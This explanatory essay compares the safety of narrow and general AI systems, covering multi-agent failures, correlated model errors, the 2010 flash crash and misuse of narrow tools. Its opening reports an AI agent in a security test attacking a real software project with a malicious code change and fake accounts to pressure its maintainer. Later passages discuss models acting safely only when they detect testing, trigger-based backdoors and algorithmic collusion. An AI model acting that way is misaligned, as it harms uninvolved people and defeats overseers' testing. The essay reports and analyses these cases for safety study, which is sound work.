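In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity puzzle, which required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. One agent, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, attacked a real software project instead. It submitted a malicious change to the project's code and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintains the project into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

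UK AISI ran the puzzle 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions in total, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of its 43 runs. The testers had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its general releases, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

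This was a competent failure that used abilities the puzzle didn't require. A narrow program that searched networks for weaknesses would have solved the puzzle or got stuck, and it could not have invented several people and written to a stranger in their names.

During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. To find out whether this mistaken belief had caused the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). On long jobs, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers stopped the job just before the malicious change, added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the agent continue. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack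 would be harmful and out of bounds.

After about four additions, the model usually answered that it would. After 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Mythos 5 described the harm when asked, but knowing about it didn't affect what the model did, so the foresight that the toaster argument relied on was not enough here. A plain prohibition failed about one time in eight, but it still worked far better than facts from which a person would have drawn the right conclusion. This is some evidence for firm rules over judgement, at least where the stakes are high.

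Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that an attack would hurt real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed clear evidence of a gap. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When Mythos 5 did give reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, they were often bad. For instance, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files.

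Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give reasons to expect a model's actions to differ from its answers. Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. An agent in the real situation would have to pick out the important facts from a long stream of messages and files, and could choose from a huge range of actions instead of two or three. In the replays, though, the model had the same summary whether it was answering or acting, so missing information can't explain the difference. Perhaps the question drew the model's attention to a consideration that it otherwise passed over while pursuing the task.

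Newer Claude models attacked less often, and Opus 5.5 did not attack at all in the replays. It also wrote more often that someone might be testing it. Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may partly explain the improvement. If so, the model might behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about how much of the improvement came from better training.

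Both organisations also treat the incident as a failure of containment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames weak operational security as well as the model's motivated reasoning and its willingness to do harm for a narrow task. Without internet access, Mythos 5 could have planned the same attack but could not have reached anyone. The harm a general agent can do therefore depends heavily on its permissions, as the principle of least privilege implies. But the testers had a reason to allow internet access, and so will companies that want useful agents.

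### Safety that depends on limited ability

Anthropic claimed in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they act on aims their developers did not intend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low. This was their best guess, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on the training meant to give the models good aims, and they did not think the company's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment.

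The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing. The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

If METR is right, the most advanced general systems of mid-2026 were safe from the worst outcomes for much the same reason that narrow systems are, because they couldn't do enough damage. That may remain true of a narrow system indefinitely, since an improved X-ray reader still only reads X-rays, but it becomes less true of general systems with each more capable model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again judged the catastrophic risk low. But it also said the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI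 that speeds up AI research. Faster research would shorten the time during which general systems are too limited to do catastrophic damage.

### Good conduct can spread too

If training on bad car advice can make a model broadly malicious, training on a little good conduct might make it behave well in general. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues tested this at Anthropic by comparing a set of specific principles with a single idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The models they used are now several generations old.

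Both versions used the same procedure. One model wrote two answers to a question, and another chose the better answer according to a written principle. The researchers used many such choices to train a preference model, which scores any answer. The specific principles discouraged five traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. The general version used nine phrasings of a single idea, for example to choose the answer that would please someone who deeply loves humanity.

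The researchers then checked which answers each preference model scored higher on nine sets of questions about traits like these. The model based on specific principles did better, but for some traits the model based on the general idea was nearly as good. The general model did worst on claims to a personal identity, where it scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time, perhaps because the link between that trait and the good of humanity is hard to see. On ordinary harmful content, which neither model had targeted, the general model did better than both the specific model and a preference model trained on people's judgements of harm. Paid human judges rated an assistant trained with the general model almost as harmless as one trained with principles aimed directly at harmful answers.

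On the questions about traits, the general idea was effective only in the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, and not in those with 52 billion or fewer. A model apparently needs a good deal of knowledge before it can apply a phrase like "best for humanity". Broad training is therefore an advantage, and it probably has the same source as emergent misalignment. A model that has learned what kind people and villains are like can extend either pattern from a few examples.

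The general principle also leaves the model to decide what "good for humanity" means. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the model will take this meaning from its training data, which may favour some groups' views in ways that are hard to detect before anyone uses the model. Kundu and colleagues found that specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms, and concluded that both general and specific principles are useful.

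Another limitation of their tests is that many questions asked whether the model would agree with a statement, such as one about shaping the world to suit its own goals. A model can answer all of these correctly and still act badly as an agent, and the attack on the software project makes this limitation more serious. Researchers have begun to apply the idea to machines that act. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) includes the one-line rule among the constitutions it compares for robots, but its scenarios come from science fiction.

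More recent experiments show that a misaligned model can be easy to repair once somebody has noticed the problem. The 200 harmless examples that corrected Wang and colleagues' model didn't need to be about ethics. Vetter and colleagues brought misaligned models back to nearly normal by turning down single features. These results fit the view behind Anthropic's constitution that narrow training has broad effects on a model. The good behavior may not be very stable, though, since a few thousand examples were enough to spoil it and 200 were enough to restore it.

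### Narrow systems with great authority

A missile-warning system does only one job, but a false alarm from it could lead to nuclear war. In November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the flare of rocket engines.

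Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty that night, reported the alert as a false alarm. He reasoned that a country would not start a nuclear war with just five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellite system was built to recognise bright flares and contained none of this knowledge, so Petrov supplied the common sense, as the doctor did for MYCIN.

The warning systems did no harm on these occasions because they could only inform people. If the Soviet system had been able to launch missiles itself, it would have been far more dangerous while being just as narrow. The system's authority matters even when a person makes the final decision, because that person may accept a false alarm. Suppose the system raises one false alarm a year and the officer on duty correctly rejects 99 in every 100. The chance that an officer accepts at least one false alarm in 50 years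 is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39%.

A narrow system can therefore still do serious harm when it fails. Its narrowness limits how many ways it can do harm, but one way is enough if it controls a missile, a power grid or a ventilator. Among the hundred jobs, one narrow system with this kind of control could do more harm than the other 99 combined.

### What a clean record leaves open

As with the two fruit-sorting rules, a perfect record fits both a rule that is always safe and one that is safe only until conditions change. The waiting-list software, for example, behaved perfectly as long as it couldn't cancel referrals. People usually judge how much harm a system might do by what it has done so far, so they can miss this risk.

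Suppose a system can meet 30 kinds of situation and can act either safely or harmfully in each. Testers have watched it in 20 of them, and it acted safely every time. It could act either way in each of the other ten, so $2^{10}=1{,}024$ rules the system could be following fit what the testers saw. Only one of these rules is safe in all 30 situations, and in any untested situation, exactly half are harmful. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general result. With $n$ situations, $k$ possible actions in each and $m$ situations observed, $k^{n-m}$ rules fit the observations, and in each unobserved situation, the same number of them lead to each action.

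Ebtekar and colleagues argue that any successful learner must start with a preference for some rules over others, and that it can't get this preference from the data alone. They favour rules that are short to write down, given what the learner already knows. "Always act safely" is shorter than the same rule with an exception. If the exception takes ten more binary digits to write, and each digit halves a rule's initial probability, the safe rule starts out 1,024 times as likely as the one with the exception.

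More testing doesn't improve those odds. If $A$ is the safe rule, $B$ the rule with the exception and $D$ the test results, then

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}.$$

Both rules predict safe behaviour in every test, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds are still 1,024 to one after a million safe runs. Only a test in a situation where the two rules differ could change the odds.

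The length of an exception also depends on what the system has already learned to represent. A model that can recognise a test needs very few extra digits to encode the rule "act safely when someone is testing". Betley and colleagues showed that a model can learn a rule like this. They trained one to write flawed code only when a request contained a particular trigger. The model then gave malicious answers to other questions, but only when the trigger was present, so testers who didn't know about it would have found nothing wrong.

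In an evaluation of two Claude models, UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts.

Researchers can sometimes tell which rule a model has learned by examining its internals, even when its behaviour fits several rules. In some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the feature for toxic characters became more active before the model's answers showed any misalignment. This method works only if researchers know which feature to watch, and Wang and colleagues found this one by studying models that had already become misaligned.

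The counting argument also applies to narrow systems, with one exception that can favour them. If testers can check every possible input, then $m=n$ and only one rule fits. Testers can come close to this with simple controllers, but not with systems that process pictures, because even a 10-by-10 black-and-white image has $2^{100}$ versions, about a million trillion trillion. A narrow system's outputs are much easier to list. A program that can only answer "flag" or "don't flag" has two, so a police force can work out how much harm each wrong answer could do before the program handles any calls. Nobody could have written a list of Mythos 5's possible outputs that included the fake accounts.

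## What happens when many narrow systems work together

The case for narrow systems usually involves many of them, because no single one can do a general system's work. Even if every system is safe, the collection may not be. A police force can list the outputs of one program, but that list doesn't cover what happens when a hundred programs act on one another's outputs. A case can fall between two systems' jobs, so neither handles it. Systems can also react to each other and amplify a small disturbance, and one fault can affect many of them at once. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) adds that a group of agents may have dangerous abilities that none of its members has.

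### Cases that fall between two jobs

Suppose one of the hospital's narrow programs checks every new prescription against the patient's records, another reorders repeat prescriptions, and a third sends blood results to the doctor who asked for them. A surgeon orders a routine blood test before an operation, and it shows that the patient's kidneys have begun to fail. A drug she has taken for years is now dangerous. The results program sends the result to the surgeon, who is thinking about the operation. The checking program doesn't run, because nobody has written a new prescription, and the reordering program orders another month's supply of the drug.

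All three programs worked correctly, so testing each one alone would have found nothing wrong. The hospital could add a rule that every kidney result triggers a check of repeat prescriptions, but only after someone has thought of this case.

The best evidence on such gaps comes from teams of AI agents. These experiments use general models in separate roles, so they tell us more about the effects of using several systems and dividing work between them than about narrowness. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found across 12 tasks that teams behaved less ethically than single agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why.

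In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

It could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them would cost an average of at least

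$$\frac{27\times 4{,}000+73\times 500}{100}=\$1{,}445 .$$

A $1,000 limit would cover treatment for only 14 patients and miss at least half the cases. The finished program therefore showed how much weight its makers had given to safety.

In one task, AI agents wrote a program to detect sepsis. Sometimes a single agent wrote the whole program, and sometimes a project manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer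 therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. They had another model read the transcripts and found that teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished sepsis program on patient data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they noticed it. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after a statistical adjustment for those three behaviours. The recommender teams behaved similarly, but their behaviour explained less of the gap.

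Adding reviewers did not reliably make teams safer, even when the reviewers were told to check for safety. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system didn't help either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. With both measures in place, teams were about as safe as single agents in nearly every test.

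An agent that keeps to its assigned task is often doing the right thing. Mythos 5 went far beyond its task when it attacked a real software project. But someone or something has to look at the whole system, and a suitable candidate is harder to find among narrow systems. Any of the eight coders could become safety lead because each is a general model that can understand all the modules. A program that only reorders prescriptions can't take on that role, so the hospital would need a person or a broader system.

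### One agent for everyone, or one each

Work can also be divided by user. If every patient has a separate agent to book appointments, each agent may serve its own patient reasonably well while the clinic as a whole does badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator, a single agent serving every user, with teams in which each user had a separate agent, using 77 scenarios that involved four kinds of shared resource. The comparison here is limited to two Claude models and to teams whose agents could message each other.

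| Shared resource | Model | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Deadline for a software release | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The first two scores are shares of the best achievable result. The clinic score is how often the clinic both gave an urgent patient a timely appointment and rebooked the patient who was displaced. In the fourth setting, which covered shared orders and holiday bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

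Larger teams generally did worse. When agents shared a computing budget, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16. For one of OpenAI's models, it fell from 82% to 25%. The scenarios differed in ways other than team size.

Letting agents message each other did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81%) than with them (69.5%) on comparable runs, perhaps because they could already share notes on patients. In the group orders, someone sent the request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of team runs. But the message was in the text that agent was working from in only 47% to 67% of them, because agents often placed the order before reading their messages.

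Paliskara and colleagues found effective fixes, but they differed by setting. A team lead helped with the computing budget, but letting only a lead place group orders made almost no difference. Blocking an order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 45.5% when the researchers simply ran them again. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' score to 95.3%, higher than the coordinator scored without those instructions. Separate agents therefore don't necessarily do worse, but their designers have to learn how each group fails before they can fix it, and they haven't had the chance to do so in an unforeseen situation.

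A coordinator has a cost as well. It needs every user's information and permissions, which gives up much of the benefit of least privilege.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Programs that trade on financial markets are narrow, and thousands of them react to one another every second. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the US futures regulator (the CFTC) and the US share-trading regulator (the SEC) published the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, that September.

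Investors were already worried about Greece's debts. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts rise and fall with the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

Tying sales to trading volume normally keeps a program from flooding a market, because high volume usually means plenty of buyers. But suppose a program sells 9% of the volume that other programs trade. If they trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, it sells 900. If they then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000, it sells 4,500, although no new buyers have arrived.

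High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, bought many of the first contracts and then began to sell them. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program responded to the rising volume by selling faster. The price of the E-mini fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes up to 2:45:27.

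At 2:45:28, sales of 1,100 contracts pushed the price down sharply within half a second, and a safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Individual shares had no such safeguard. Many firms had built their trading systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that a person could assess the situation. This was a reasonable fallback for each firm, but, as with the Waymo cars in the power cut, it did damage when many systems used it at once. Most of the buyers disappeared, and orders to sell then met placeholder offers to buy for as little as one cent, which nobody had expected to use. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from the prices of moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

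People still disagree about the cause. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that they said contributed to the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the collapse and that they traded the same way that day as on the three days before. This makes it harder to prevent such events by testing programs separately, because a tester who had examined the high-frequency programs earlier that week would have seen the same behaviour.

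### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general account of accidents like this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Perrow argued that two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see at the time. The second is tight coupling, where one event follows another quickly, with little slack and no easy way to stop. In a system with both, small failures will sometimes combine faster than anyone can understand them, however careful the staff are. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds interactions.

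The theory doesn't imply that every large collection of systems is dangerous. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people can usually fix a problem in one department before it spreads. The hospital's twenty programs are also loosely coupled if they leave their results in a queue for staff to read in the morning, but they become tightly coupled if each one acts on the others' results within seconds.

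Engineers can therefore answer Perrow by putting limits between components to loosen the coupling. For example, the five-second pause in Chicago responded to the movement of the price, so it worked without anyone diagnosing what had gone wrong, and the same rule would have worked for a cause that nobody had imagined. The rule that agents must read their messages before placing an order is another limit of this kind. Such limits are easier to add to separate systems, because work passes between them at known points. When one general agent does everything in a single train of thought, engineers have fewer places to put a limit.

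After the flash crash, US regulators introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares. On 24 August 2015, when prices fell sharply at the opening, a later version of these rules halted trading nearly 1,300 times. Many of the halts affected funds that hold baskets of shares, and the funds were hard to value while some trading was stopped. Perrow was right that safety devices can also interact. Still, the pauses suggest that designers can contain many of these accidents if stopping for a few seconds or minutes is safe.

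### Programs written separately that fail together

Limits between systems don't protect against a fault that all the systems share. N-version programming is an old idea meant to avoid shared faults. Separate teams write programs for the same job, and a computer takes the majority answer. If the programs failed independently, two would rarely be wrong at once. The Airbus A310 used a simpler version for its wing flaps, with two programs and an automatic disconnection if they disagreed too much.

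*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After a program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million more tests.

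The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. If $p_i$ is program $i$'s failure rate, independence implies that the chance of two or more failing on the same test is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{27}(1-p_i)-\sum_{i=1}^{27}p_i\prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j).$$

With the measured rates, this predicts about 126 shared failures in a million tests. The tests produced 1,255, about ten times as many. In two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

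Some students made the same mistakes. For instance, a program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Programs from different universities also shared failures, so a common teacher can't be the whole explanation. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence suggests, not that it never works.

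Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the acceptance tests. If the programs had failed independently, a million tests would be expected to produce 115 shared failures, but they produced 429. Many of these failures occurred where the specification, which all the agents shared, was hard or ambiguous.

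Voting still cut failures by about two-thirds, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. More than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, a group of three would have averaged only about 0.3 failures.

### Different models, same mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes even when different companies build them. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both get a general-knowledge question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% for questions about Colombian law. Taking the majority answer of 15 models gave 84.3% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting was not a reliable way to tell which one.

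*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. For nine models with an average correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independence predicted less than one.

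Better models don't directly solve this problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies and have different designs. They make fewer mistakes in total, but the mistakes that remain are harder to catch by comparing models.

Multiple-choice tests may also make combinations of models look safer than they are. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found almost no multiple-choice questions that every model got wrong, but some open-ended questions in mathematics, programming and science that all of them did. When every model is wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can produce the right one. The hospital's open-ended work, such as advising a patient, is more like the open-ended questions than like a multiple-choice test.

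Shared errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If the employers had ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 had used the same model, they would have rejected the same three-quarters of applicants. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, but when one model misjudged a good applicant, the next employer's model would often have done the same.

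### What diversity buys

The usual advice is to have models from different families check each other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may gain little. They had 15 models judge whether claims were true, and measured how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

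$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

If two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims will get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within families by one method, 9.8% would. Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation to 0.26, which would lower the share in this example to 8.2%. Keeping the higher correlation but halving each model's error rate would lower it to 4.2%. In the actual experiment, changing families reduced shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% by that method, but increased them from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. An organisation that has to choose between a more accurate checker and one that differs more from the model it checks should usually take the more accurate one.

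Combining different models can still improve reliability. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and then simulated majority votes. Votes among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the vote gave less than 30% of that expected improvement. The choice of model made much more difference than the programming language or the wording of the request.

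These results suggest that specialised tools built on one base model are only a little more diverse than copies of one general system. In Kim and colleagues' study, two Meta models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. One of them was built by adding image processing to a close relative of the other. Training a base model on different narrow jobs might make the products differ more, but changing the instructions or the menus probably would not.

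Dividing permissions among narrow tools that share a base model can limit the harm from a fault, but it doesn't make the fault much less likely to appear in all of them. If the base model behind the hospital's twenty tools misreads a particular dialect, the booking and translation tools will both misread it, just as two copies of a general assistant would.

Narrow systems trained separately on different data should be less likely to fail together. A chest X-ray reader and a program that predicts demand for beds share the hospital's computers, and a crisis could make both jobs harder, but they have little else in common that could cause both to fail. The studies of language models don't measure such systems, and Knight and Leveson's result is a reason not to assume that their failures are independent. But two programs that do different jobs can't check each other's answers. To check an answer,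 the hospital would want a second source of evidence more than a second model. Radar was such a source for the officers who doubted the missile warnings.

### Whether narrow agents might collude

Besides failing together by accident, several narrow agents might collude against people's interests, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warned. An agent that writes messages, one that moves money and one that runs computer code may each be too limited to do much harm, but together they would have many of a general agent's abilities. The Cooperative AI Foundation quotes an earlier warning that groups might develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual".

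Narrow programs have already colluded in a limited sense. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues published an experiment with simulated companies whose programs could only set a price. Each program learned by trial and error which prices brought the most profit, and could not message its rivals. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs too, which made the cut unprofitable, and then prices gradually rose again. Another group of economists found that where two German petrol stations competed, profit margins rose after both had apparently adopted pricing software, but not after only one had.

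These petrol-pricing programs show that agents can reach a harmful arrangement without general intelligence, instructions to cooperate or a channel for conspiring. Limiting communication may therefore not be enough where agents can observe the results of each other's actions. However, high petrol prices are far less serious than a loss of human control, and the programs had no plan to deceive anyone.

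Drexler was more optimistic, and argued that people can make collusion unlikely by using systems with different designs, training and goals, and by restricting what they remember and exchange. Collusion among many such systems would be fragile, because any one of them could expose it by reporting the others. That argument is weaker for products built on the same base model, which may respond to a situation in similar ways without any agreement. The argument also depends on testing agents together. A regulator who tested one of Calvano's pricing programs against a rival with a fixed price would have seen only an ordinary search for the most profitable price.

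## Uses that the designers did not foresee

People use AI systems for purposes their designers never planned, and narrow and general systems then go wrong in different ways. A narrow tool limits what anyone can ask for, but it can't distinguish a good purpose from a bad one. A general system can recognise a harmful request and refuse it, but it also receives many more kinds of request, and people can sometimes persuade it to comply with harmful ones.

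### Face recognition on driving licences

Many US states run face recognition on driving licence photos to catch people applying for a second licence under a false name. The police found that the same search could identify an unknown person from a photo. *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a 2016 report from Georgetown University's law school, found that at least 26 states let the police run or request searches of licence photos. In 2019, records obtained by Georgetown researchers showed that immigration officers had used such searches in Utah and Vermont. Both states let people who were in the country illegally apply for permission to drive, so these residents had given their photos in order to drive lawfully.

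The software only ever compared a face with a large collection of stored ones and listed the closest matches. Because it was narrow, nobody could use it for other tasks, such as reading people's letters, but officials could still use it on different people for a different reason. Testing its accuracy would not have revealed this change, because only the people running the searches and their use of the results had changed.

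A new use often brings new conditions. Licence offices photograph people from the front in good light, while police pictures often come from security cameras. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after a face-recognition search matched a blurred picture from the shop's camera to his old licence photo. He had nothing to do with the theft but spent about 30 hours in custody. At a licence office, a wrong match might only have led a clerk to check his papers. So a new use can make the same program's mistakes both more frequent and more harmful.

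### Designing medicines and poisons

In 2022, researchers at a small American drug company reported that a program they used to look for new medicines could also design toxic molecules. They normally used its predictions of toxicity to avoid harming patients, but the same predictions would help someone who wanted to cause harm. They had worked in the field for years without considering misuse until the organisers of a conference on weapons threats asked them to speak about it. They didn't make any of the molecules, and producing a weapon would take much more work than designing a molecule.

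A precise specification would not have helped here, because the program did what its makers built it to do and only the user's aim was different. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that people who worry only about general AI overlook this kind of risk, since a malicious expert needs just one model with powerful biological abilities.

Narrow scientific tools have the practical advantage that few people want them. A company that sells drug-design software to 200 laboratories can check each buyer and refuse to sell to any it can't identify, whereas a company with hundreds of millions of users can't investigate them all. But this safeguard depends entirely on the supplier's conduct, and it disappears if someone publishes the program or a customer passes it on.

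### What people ask general systems to do

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) sorts a large sample of ChatGPT messages by topic. In nearly four-fifths of conversations, people wanted practical guidance, information or help with writing. Programming made up 4.2% of messages, relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, and games and role play 0.4%. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in the year to June 2025.

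Even a small share of use can be large in absolute terms. By July 2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, so a category with 1.9% of them would account for about 340 million. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

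OpenAI had not sold ChatGPT as a crisis service. The hospital's booking program would probably receive few messages like these and return an error if one arrived. ChatGPT can respond, which may greatly help or harm a person. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the kind of answer the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The testers chose hard cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower, but even a low rate would affect many people.

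A company that has published figures like these can hardly call the use unforeseen. A company that runs a general system on its own computers can study what people ask and discover a new use within days, though this means analysing private conversations. A company whose face-matching software runs on a state's computers may not learn about a new use until newspapers report it.

### Robots that follow any instruction

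A general system that can move objects creates further problems. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) is about household robots that would take any instruction in ordinary language. It sets out the hazards to expect and a research programme for dealing with them, but reports no experiments.

Engineers have traditionally made robots safe by defining a set $F$ of dangerous physical states, such as touching a person too hard, and keeping the robot out of it. If $x_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings at time $t$, the requirement is

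$$x_t \notin F \quad \text{for all } t.$$

This has worked well for collisions and falls, because engineers can describe those states in terms of positions, speeds and forces. But a household robot can do harm without hitting anything. It can safely hand an uncut blueberry to an adult but not to a one-year-old, who might choke on it, and turn off a building's electricity only during scheduled maintenance. The dangerous set therefore depends on the context $c$, and the requirement becomes $x_t \notin F(c_t)$. Nobody can write down $F(c)$ for every context. The harm may also come long after the mistake, as when a robot leaves a blanket on a heater.

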